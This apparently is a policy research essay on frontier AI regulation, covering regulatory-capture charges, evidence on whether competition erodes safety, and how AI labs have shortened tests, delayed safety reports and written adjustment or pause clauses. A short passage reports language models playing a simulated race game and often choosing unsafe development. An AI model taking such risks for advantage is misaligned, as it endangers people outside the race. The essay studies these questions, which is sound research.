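Investors made this kind of accusation long before AI was a political issue. In *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied it to Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits, a start-up that sold health insurance to businesses. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives an older example in his Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), recalling that in 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board never let a new airline onto the main American routes.

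Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied this secondhand account, which has not been confirmed.

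According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Joe Lonsdale warned in September 2026 that the safety rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. His criticism is harder to dismiss as a rival's complaint, because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if it faced fewer competitors. He still has a stake in the debate, though, because he co-founded Palantir, which signed the open-weights letter.

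Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, worries more about the effect of the warnings than about the motives behind them. According to a summary of a podcast, *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026), he thinks American pessimism is a bigger threat than the technology. He contrasts the roughly 30% of Americans who are optimistic about AI with about 70% in China. His argument assumes that Amodei is wrong but allows that he may be sincere.

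The charge that incumbents seek strict rules to protect themselves is most plausible when the rules concern open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, have both warned policymakers about powerful open ones. Amodei's stated reason is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This is true, but cheaper open models also take customers from Anthropic. The campaign against distillation raises the same suspicion. Interconnects calls it "largely a regulatory capture campaign" because the proposed remedies would greatly benefit the companies behind it.

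Ball gave these critics an unusually direct example. In July 2026, a month after joining OpenAI, he argued that the government should create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese open-weight models. Such uncertainty could deter cautious business customers even without a ban. He withdrew the suggestion after the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the Andreessen Horowitz investor Martin Casado objected, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

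Ball had also worried that free models would remove the money needed to develop new ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch have decided the best models are not worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition, and that people will keep paying for those models if they really are valuable. The article finds it more plausible to argue that a state-backed rival might be dumping, which means selling below cost to damage an American industry. Even then, the remedy would be a trade measure, and the case for it would not depend on whether the models were dangerous.

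### Exemptions and the design of tests

Amodei's main answer to Sacks is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cites SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, which he says exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers that train very large models still have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The testing he proposes would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. His preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models, so that challengers, including open-weight developers, could catch up.

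These exemptions remove much of the cost burden on smaller companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would no longer pay the $20 million. A company that had just reached $500 million would pay 4% of its revenue, which is bearable but still about 130 times the share Anthropic would pay.

Amodei also disputes the idea that regulation always concentrates power. He argues that AI already concentrates it because the best models need so much computing power, and that open weights only partly help because people still need chips to run them. In his view, fair institutions can limit what the strongest firms do, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice would.

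Critics reply that today's exemption may not last, because legislators can lower a threshold and successful companies can grow past it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a lower limit than SB 53, and Anthropic objected to it at the time. That objection counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but the difference between the bills also shows how much a threshold can change. A threshold based on capability can come to cover more models without a new vote. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and Interconnects predicts that one will soon match Mythos, which could bring it under government checks.

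The design of a safety test can matter more than its threshold. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, but developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. A test that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore exclude every open-weight model, including harmless ones. A better test would estimate how much damage a model could do if its developer lost control of it, and require the ability to withdraw it only above some level of danger. This rule could still restrict mainly open models, but it would do so for safety reasons.

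Who writes and runs the tests also matters. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. This would give Anthropic an advantage over firms with different methods, even if Anthropic's methods were the best available. But a government that needs a workable test will look at existing ones, and few organisations outside the leading laboratories have much experience with these tests.

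In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary and the company can end it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work may soon apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

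The problem could grow if the industry creates its own regulator. Amodei supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), in October 2026 the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. Such a body could draw on the companies' knowledge, but it would also give them a chance to shape the tests their challengers must pass.

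Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* finds it convenient that acting on Amodei's fears would crush his competition. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the warnings are dishonest, because a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous might issue the same warnings as one that only wanted to shut out rivals. The two would behave differently when a safety measure hurt their own business and helped a competitor, so the terms of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its speeches.

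### The view that concentrated power must come first

Anti-monopoly writers are also suspicious of Anthropic, but they do not conclude that governments should regulate less. In their view, a few very powerful firms will bend the law to suit themselves, weakening rules that cost them money and supporting rules that hurt their rivals. These writers therefore think a government that wants good rules must first reduce the firms' power, or at least keep the firms out of the drafting.

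Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, considers regulation necessary but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf takes a similar view. He accepts that Amodei believes what he says but is not reassured, because Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the company's stock market listing.

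In July 2026, OpenAI warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, and within days it joined Google in signing a letter defending them. Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's two positions are compatible if it wants some open models and some limits, but it has not said what those limits would be. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questions whether the leading companies' support for open models is genuine.

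Meta presents itself as an opponent of concentrated power, though Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. He wants the law to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which would help a company that trails the leaders. He also supports limits on chip exports, which slow down foreign competitors. Platformer notes that Meta has set up four political committees to fight state AI rules, and criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who holds power rather than of how to control AI systems. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* raises a similar objection to Andreessen Horowitz's defence of "little tech", because Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

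These writers prefer rules that a public authority enforces without the industry's permission. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Some companies want an exemption from antitrust law so they can discuss slowing down together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request "a ruse", though they also propose a way to organise safety talks. Stopping cloud companies from owning shares in laboratories would also fit this view, as would banning contracts that tie a laboratory to one cloud.

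The main objection is that if firms are weaker, there may also be more of them, and they may race harder, as firms do in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If those models are right, breaking up a leading developer could make AI more dangerous. A government can also inspect three laboratories more easily than thirty.

But a government can reduce a firm's power without creating another frontier developer, by making the firm pay for a larger share of the damage it causes or by making it easier for customers to leave. The second measure would also slow the race in Gan's model, because it would reduce the prize for arriving first. So the objection is much stronger against breaking up developers than against reducing the rewards of dominance.

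Time is a bigger problem for those who want to deal with concentration first. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court did not order a remedy until September 2025. In AI, the lead changes hands every few months. If dangerous models arrive within a few years, governments will have to write safety rules while the large firms are still powerful, and will need to find ways to limit the firms' influence over the drafting.

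### The questions of fact behind the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk people should accept for cheaper and more widely available AI, but much of it depends on facts, including whether competition lowers safety. If it does, Zuckerberg's hope that many laboratories will check one another looks dangerous, and so does an antitrust policy that adds frontier developers. If rivals mostly make each other more careful, the case for strict rules is weaker.

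The firms' conduct is also evidence, including whether they shortened tests when a rival was about to release a product and whether those that warn about AI have accepted burdensome limits on themselves. If a company has repeatedly supported rules that hurt its own business, Sacks's account of its motives becomes less likely. Lobbying against measures it praised in public would support the anti-monopoly view.

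People also disagree about how often an industry's influence over its rules becomes capture. Every regulator needs information from the firms it regulates, and the Civil Aeronautics Board is only one case. If most agencies in other industries ended up like the board, Amodei's proposed tests would need much stronger protection from Anthropic and its rivals. Sacks's argument would be much weaker if safety agencies usually improved safety despite industry pressure.

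The remaining question is whether rivals can agree to hold back. If they can, developers may need fewer binding rules, although governments would have to make sure that a safety agreement did not become a cartel. If such agreements collapse whenever one firm sees a chance to get ahead, a common rule needs a government to enforce it, and covering models built in China needs more than one government.

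## Whether competition lowers safety: experiments and other industries

The race models assume that a firm will give up some safety when a rival gets close. Researchers have tested this idea by paying people to race each other in an online game, and by studying industries where the number of competitors changed. The games are closer to the theory, but the industry studies involve real firms and harm.

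### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

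Each round also earned a player some points:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development earned a player 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did, but it created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

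They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. From the second round onward, the groups behaved as follows:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. The 10% group took more risks, but the researchers added it only after seeing how the other groups behaved. It also had more South African members (69%, against 23% of the 60% group). The difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

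The prize helps explain why a higher risk made so little difference. The average race lasts nine rounds. If both players choose safe development in all nine, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one player chooses unsafe development once, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, a single unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10%, so that player can expect about 99 points. The game therefore resembles the AI industry only if a very small lead there is worth a great deal.

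The rival's last move best predicted what a player would do next. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. But some pairs may have been riskier than others from the start, and when the researchers allowed for this, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

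The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had found nothing. The rules may have produced some of the effect. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning had no reason to be careful, whereas an AI developer that is far behind can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

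Every player in the experiment had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. The experiment can therefore show how people react to a competitor's moves, but not that competition makes them act less safely.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of choices that were unsafe ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure of 56%.

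The models also reacted to risk in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so only 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at all three risk levels. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking had a larger effect, raising unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore better evidence of how models follow instructions than of a fixed attitude to risk.

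Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model took steadily more risks as the number of players rose, but the points for each round also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of competition itself.

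A model can also produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

Both experiments are weak evidence of how an AI company would behave. The players could earn a bonus of at most £5 and made each decision within two minutes, while a developer's managers can take weeks and must answer to lawyers, engineers and investors. Players could also harm only themselves, so the experiments leave out the safety externality. Real firms might take more risk than the players did when most of the damage would fall on strangers.

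### Inspectors who compete for customers

In vehicle inspection, the harm does fall mostly on strangers. Drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test, but other people breathe most of the pollution when a car passes that should have failed. An inspector who passes such a car may win a loyal repair customer.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. A station's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival led a station to pass about 1 in 100 of the cars that should have failed.

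That effect is small, but several comparisons suggest that competition caused it. Stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, were not more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among stations open to the public, the effect appeared mainly with cars built before 2001, whose test results were easier to manipulate. New stations responded most strongly to nearby rivals, probably because they had to win customers and could not offer a discount.

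Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same cars and companies before and after a new competitor arrived. The pass rate at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so the share of cars that failed fell by about half. Measured air pollution increased by about 20%.

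Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. Companies knew about a year in advance that it was coming, and were probably trying to become known for easy passes before they had to compete with it for the area's drivers. They did this even though they could lose their licences for cheating.

The results in Chile and New York probably differ because the markets started with different numbers of competitors. In Chile, most of the increase in leniency occurred when an area went from one company to two, and further companies added little. Most New York stations already had rivals within driving distance, so one more made little difference. If AI followed the same pattern, a fifth leading developer would do far less harm than the second did, and removing one of five would do little good.

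As an exception, Barahona and colleagues found no sign that accidents increased when companies became more lenient about safety checks on parts such as brakes. This may be because drivers still learned about the faults and repaired them, or drove more carefully, since they would be in the car if the brakes failed.

An AI developer resembles a carmaker more than an inspection station. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions measured on the road and found more cheating by carmakers where competition was fiercer. An outside evaluator that a developer chooses and pays is more like an inspection station. If many evaluators compete for a few developers' business, the lenient ones may get most of it. Barahona and colleagues propose having a single vehicle inspection company in each area, or assigning drivers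 to stations and charging them to switch. A government could similarly assign evaluators to AI developers.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and wants a high rating whether or not it deserves one. Investors, who lose money if the rating is wrong, use it for free.

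Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the credit rating market until a third, Fitch, expanded. Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry, with its average share rising from 17% to 42% in real estate between the first and second halves of 1995 to 2006, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded.

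Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings where Fitch grew, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. In one of Becker and Milbourn's analyses, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. This pattern could also appear if defaults were harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, but that is less likely because companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in those industries.

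Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition weakened the rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An accurate rating brings no immediate reward, because defaults are rare and may come years later. An agency disappoints a client today in order to keep investors' trust and earn more in future, and it has less reason to do so if a rival will take part of that future income. Companies may also have started shopping around for the most generous agency.

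### Banks with less to lose

Economists have made the same argument about banks. A bank that fails loses its charter value, the profit it could expect from staying in business. This loss matters especially when the government insures deposits, because insured depositors have little reason to avoid a risky bank.

Suppose riskier loans would add $6 million to a bank's expected profit but raise its chance of failing by 10 percentage points. If its charter is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million and the bank should refuse. If competition cuts the charter's value to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $4 million and the loans become worth making, even though they are just as risky.

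Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this explanation for the wave of American bank problems in the 1980s. The working-paper version, Keeley (1988), used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with lower charter values took more risk and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* describes growing competition from the 1960s onward as a likely reason those values fell. But inflation and interest rates also changed sharply in these years, so it is hard to say how much of the extra risk came from competition.

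Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed" and described how competition can reduce risk rather than raise it. A bank with little competition can charge more interest on loans. Its borrowers then need larger profits to repay it, so they choose riskier projects and default more often. Competition lowers interest rates, so borrowers take less risk.

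Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, tested a model in which competition makes banks less likely to fail. Data from about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries supported the model. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* replies that a bank whose borrowers become safer can respond by lending to riskier ones. In its model, banks take on more new risk than they lost, because competition also reduces their future profits.

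Only one side's argument in this dispute carries over easily to AI. The effect that Boyd and de Nicoló identified depends on borrowers who gamble with a bank's money, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent of these borrowers. Like banks, though, developers have future profits to lose, and the public would pay for much of the damage from a very large accident, as it does when a government rescues depositors. Keeley's argument suggests that developers would have less reason to be careful if more competition reduced those profits. But this holds only for an accident that would threaten the firm's survival.

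### Hospitals and airlines

English hospitals show that competition can also save lives. From 2006, patients could choose among several hospitals for planned treatment. The government paid a fixed price for each kind of operation, so hospitals could attract patients only by being better or more convenient. The economists Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals before and after the reform and found that death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from, and that spending did not rise.

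An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s, local health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for patients and negotiated the price. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals facing more competition reduced their waiting times but had higher death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see how long patients waited, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates for most of that decade. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits in ways that worsened aspects of care that buyers could not see.

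The reforms differed in both how prices were set and what information was available, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. AI is closer to the 1990s system in both respects. Developers set their own prices, and customers can judge a model's speed and usefulness much more easily than its resistance to misuse.

Evidence from airlines suggests that a shortage of money can be dangerous even when a company's own customers are at risk. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose reported on the accident records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Lower profits were followed by more accidents, especially at the smaller airlines. An airline under financial pressure may spend less on maintenance and training, which passengers can't easily notice.

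Rose measured profits, not the number of competitors, so the finding supports the case against competition only where competition reduces profits. The United States began letting airlines compete freely on fares and routes in 1978, and the industry's accident rate continued to fall. Federal safety rules stayed in force, and aircraft also improved. This is consistent with the idea that a common rule can protect safety while firms compete on price, but doesn't prove it. Rose's result is most worrying when applied to an AI developer that is losing money and needs a successful release to raise more.

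### Where frontier AI fits

Much of the difference between these cases comes down to who suffers from poor safety and what the buyer can see:

| Case | Who suffers most | What the buyer can see | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Other people | Whether a station is lenient | Less safe |
| Credit ratings | Investors, who do not pay the agency | The rating, but not its accuracy | Less accurate |
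| Banks | Owners and the deposit insurer | Little of the bank's risk | Disputed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Patients, who did not buy the care | Waiting times | Less safe |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients, who chose the hospital | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Safer |

Competition improves safety when buyers want safety for themselves and can recognise it. When the harm falls on others, better information can make matters worse, because a driver who knows which inspection station is lenient will go there.

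Frontier AI fits more than one row of the table. If a coding model deletes a company's files, the company that bought the model suffers, will probably notice, and can switch to a competitor. The hospital results after 2006 give some reason to expect competition to reduce such failures. But customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, so competition could push developers to weaken their filters against misuse, much as it pushed inspectors to be more lenient.

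A model can become more reliable and more dangerous at the same time, so evidence that competition has reduced everyday errors would not show that it has made developers more careful about biological weapons or loss of control. Customers may be unable to detect even some of the risks to themselves. A company can test a model on its own work for a week and still miss a fault that appears once in a million uses.

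The effect of competition also depends on whether a failure hurts only the firm responsible. If customers leave a careless developer for a careful one, more rivals give each developer a stronger reason to be careful. But if an accident discredits the whole industry, caution doesn't give a developer that advantage, and having only a few firms is better because each bears more of the loss. AI could face either kind of failure. A leak of customers' data would probably hurt one company, whereas a deadly attack with an AI-designed virus could bring strict rules for all of them. None of the industry studies directly compares the two kinds of failure, so this condition has the least evidence behind it.

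### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could run a better experiment fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to develop a technology alone or against a rival, and varying whether the player or a bystander bears the losses from accidents. If players took more risks with a rival only when a bystander bore the losses, that would support the explanation drawn from vehicle inspections. Researchers could also vary the size of the prize to test whether players still ignore the risk when a tiny lead no longer wins everything.

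A study of real developers would need their internal records of how long they planned to test each model, how long they tested it, which problems they found, and which of those they had not fixed by release. Researchers could then compare each company's decisions when a competitor was close to a release with its decisions when none was. Testing time alone would be a poor measure, because better tools can make tests faster, so independent evaluators should also examine the released models and count the dangers that the developer missed.

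The main difficulty is that developers choose their release dates partly in response to one another. If a company cuts its tests short just before a rival's launch, the rival may have rushed that launch in response to the company. Barahona and colleagues largely avoided this problem because Chile's government decided when new inspection companies entered the market. For AI, researchers would need a delay unrelated to the other firms' plans, such as one caused by a power failure at a rival's data centre.

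Government action could also provide one. In June 2026 the authorities held up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which temporarily eased the pressure on Google from its two closest competitors. If Google's records showed that it extended its tests during those weeks and shortened them once the restrictions ended, that would be some of the most direct evidence so far. It would still be a single case, and Google might have tested longer because it feared the government would stop its models next. With only a few leading developers, a convincing study would have to combine many such episodes, and the companies would have to open their records.

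## What AI companies did with testing and releases under competition

Frontier developers have not given researchers access to records of their testing and release decisions, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, published policies and company announcements. These sources show that firms have shortened tests and weakened promises, and have also held models back, but they provide much less evidence of why.

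### OpenAI's testing time in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people who knew the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. GPT-4's testers had six months, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes a tester of o3, a model OpenAI released that month, who thought the company was hurrying because demand for the model had grown and called this "a recipe for disaster".

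Most of the later coverage repeats what those eight people said, so it adds no independent evidence. The evaluator METR provided some when it wrote that it had only three weeks to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, that it tested an earlier version of o3, and that more thorough tests would probably reveal more.

| Model | Who had the time | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released 2023) | Testers in general | Six months |
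| o3 (released April 2025) | Some testers | Less than a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (released April 2025) | METR | Three weeks |

These figures measure different things. Six months was roughly the whole period from the end of GPT-4's training to its release, whereas less than a week was the time particular testers had with o3. Microsoft also put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot five weeks before OpenAI released the model, so some of the public was using it before the six months were up. Testing time therefore did fall, but by less than a direct comparison of the two figures suggests.

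Shorter testing can miss dangerous capabilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a one-week test would have missed them.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. It answered the complaint that outsiders were testing earlier versions by saying that these were "basically identical" to the released models. Four days after the newspaper's report, the company published a new edition of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which expands on this argument. OpenAI explains there that it can now improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs tests that keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. An internal committee then decides whether to ask for slower work, such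 as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

Automation can speed up tests that a company already knows how to run. It helps less with finding a danger that nobody has thought to test for, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find one. Some tests also take time however good the software is, such as training special versions of a model to see how much harm a determined user could get out of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, questioned whether the company was still doing this with its most advanced models.

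Better tools and competition can both help explain shorter testing. Tools can turn a month of testing into a week, but the company still has to decide whether to use the other three weeks for more tests or release the model earlier. A close rival makes the earlier release more attractive. The tester's remark about demand suggests that OpenAI chose speed for commercial reasons, but it is one person's view of a decision that managers made. GPT-4 had a clear lead when it came out and o3 did not, which fits the race models, but two releases are far too few to establish a pattern.

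### Models released before their safety reports

With each major model, developers usually publish a system card or model card, a report that describes the safety tests and their results. In the spring of 2025, several of these reports were late or missing. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, and xAI still had none months after it launched Grok 3. Swan calls Meta's report on Llama 4 vague.

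The companies gave explanations. Google considered the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it had carried out safety tests. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. OpenAI's explanation is at least consistent with its framework, which covers new models only if they could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that earlier safeguards don't address.

Because the report was late, nobody outside Google could check for several weeks whether the tests were adequate, while the public was already using the model. The delay does not prove that the tests themselves were late. Cost is a poor explanation for it, since writing up finished tests is cheap compared with training a model. A shortage of staff is more plausible, because the people who write the report are often the ones who ran the tests and may already be busy with the next model. Competition probably made the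 companies less willing to hold a release until the report was ready, but a firm with no rivals might also skip a document that no law required.

Since January 2026, California's disclosure law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they release it. The law does not set how long the tests must take, so a developer under pressure can still save time by shortening its tests.

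### Adjustment clauses

Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

To relax its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Swan writes that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had released a similar one, but leaves out all of these conditions.

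Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. The clause would let OpenAI lower its own rate to 60% if it concluded that people with bad intentions would use the rival's model anyway. If every developer had this clause and followed it, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, because each would need a less careful rival to justify the change. But a single careless developer would allow the others to lower their safeguards to just above its level. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, make this more likely.

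OpenAI makes all these judgments itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on the new edition, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards are good enough.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When its safety committee decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to announce this, because it is part of every such decision.

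Other companies have dealt with rivals differently. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers did. Meta's threshold, in its framework from the same month, depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta could release an equally dangerous model without crossing that threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by comparing models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not change when a competitor releases something. xAI's August 2025 framework contains fixed numbers, such as a limit of one in 20 restricted biological and chemical questions answered.

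In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and it still applied the framework's definitions that September. An adjustment clause shows that a company expects competition to affect its safeguards, but not that competition has already affected them. OpenAI did not invoke its clause when it announced the release of its most dangerous model.

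### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The previous year's edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place, though its adjustment clause already qualified that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

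The July 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out when the company will still delay a model because of how it compares with its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
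| Every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has such a model without strong safeguards | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped double the pace of AI progress. The promises in the table to delay do not apply to weaker models, even if those models might be dangerous in other ways.

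The public would most want somebody to stop in the case in the last row, which is also the most likely case in a close race. Anthropic argues that careful developers who paused alone would fall behind and lose the ability to do useful safety research. In Gan's model, though, even one firm's restraint lowers the risk somewhat.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any case for going ahead that depends heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway. The company must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, though this does not commit it to pausing.

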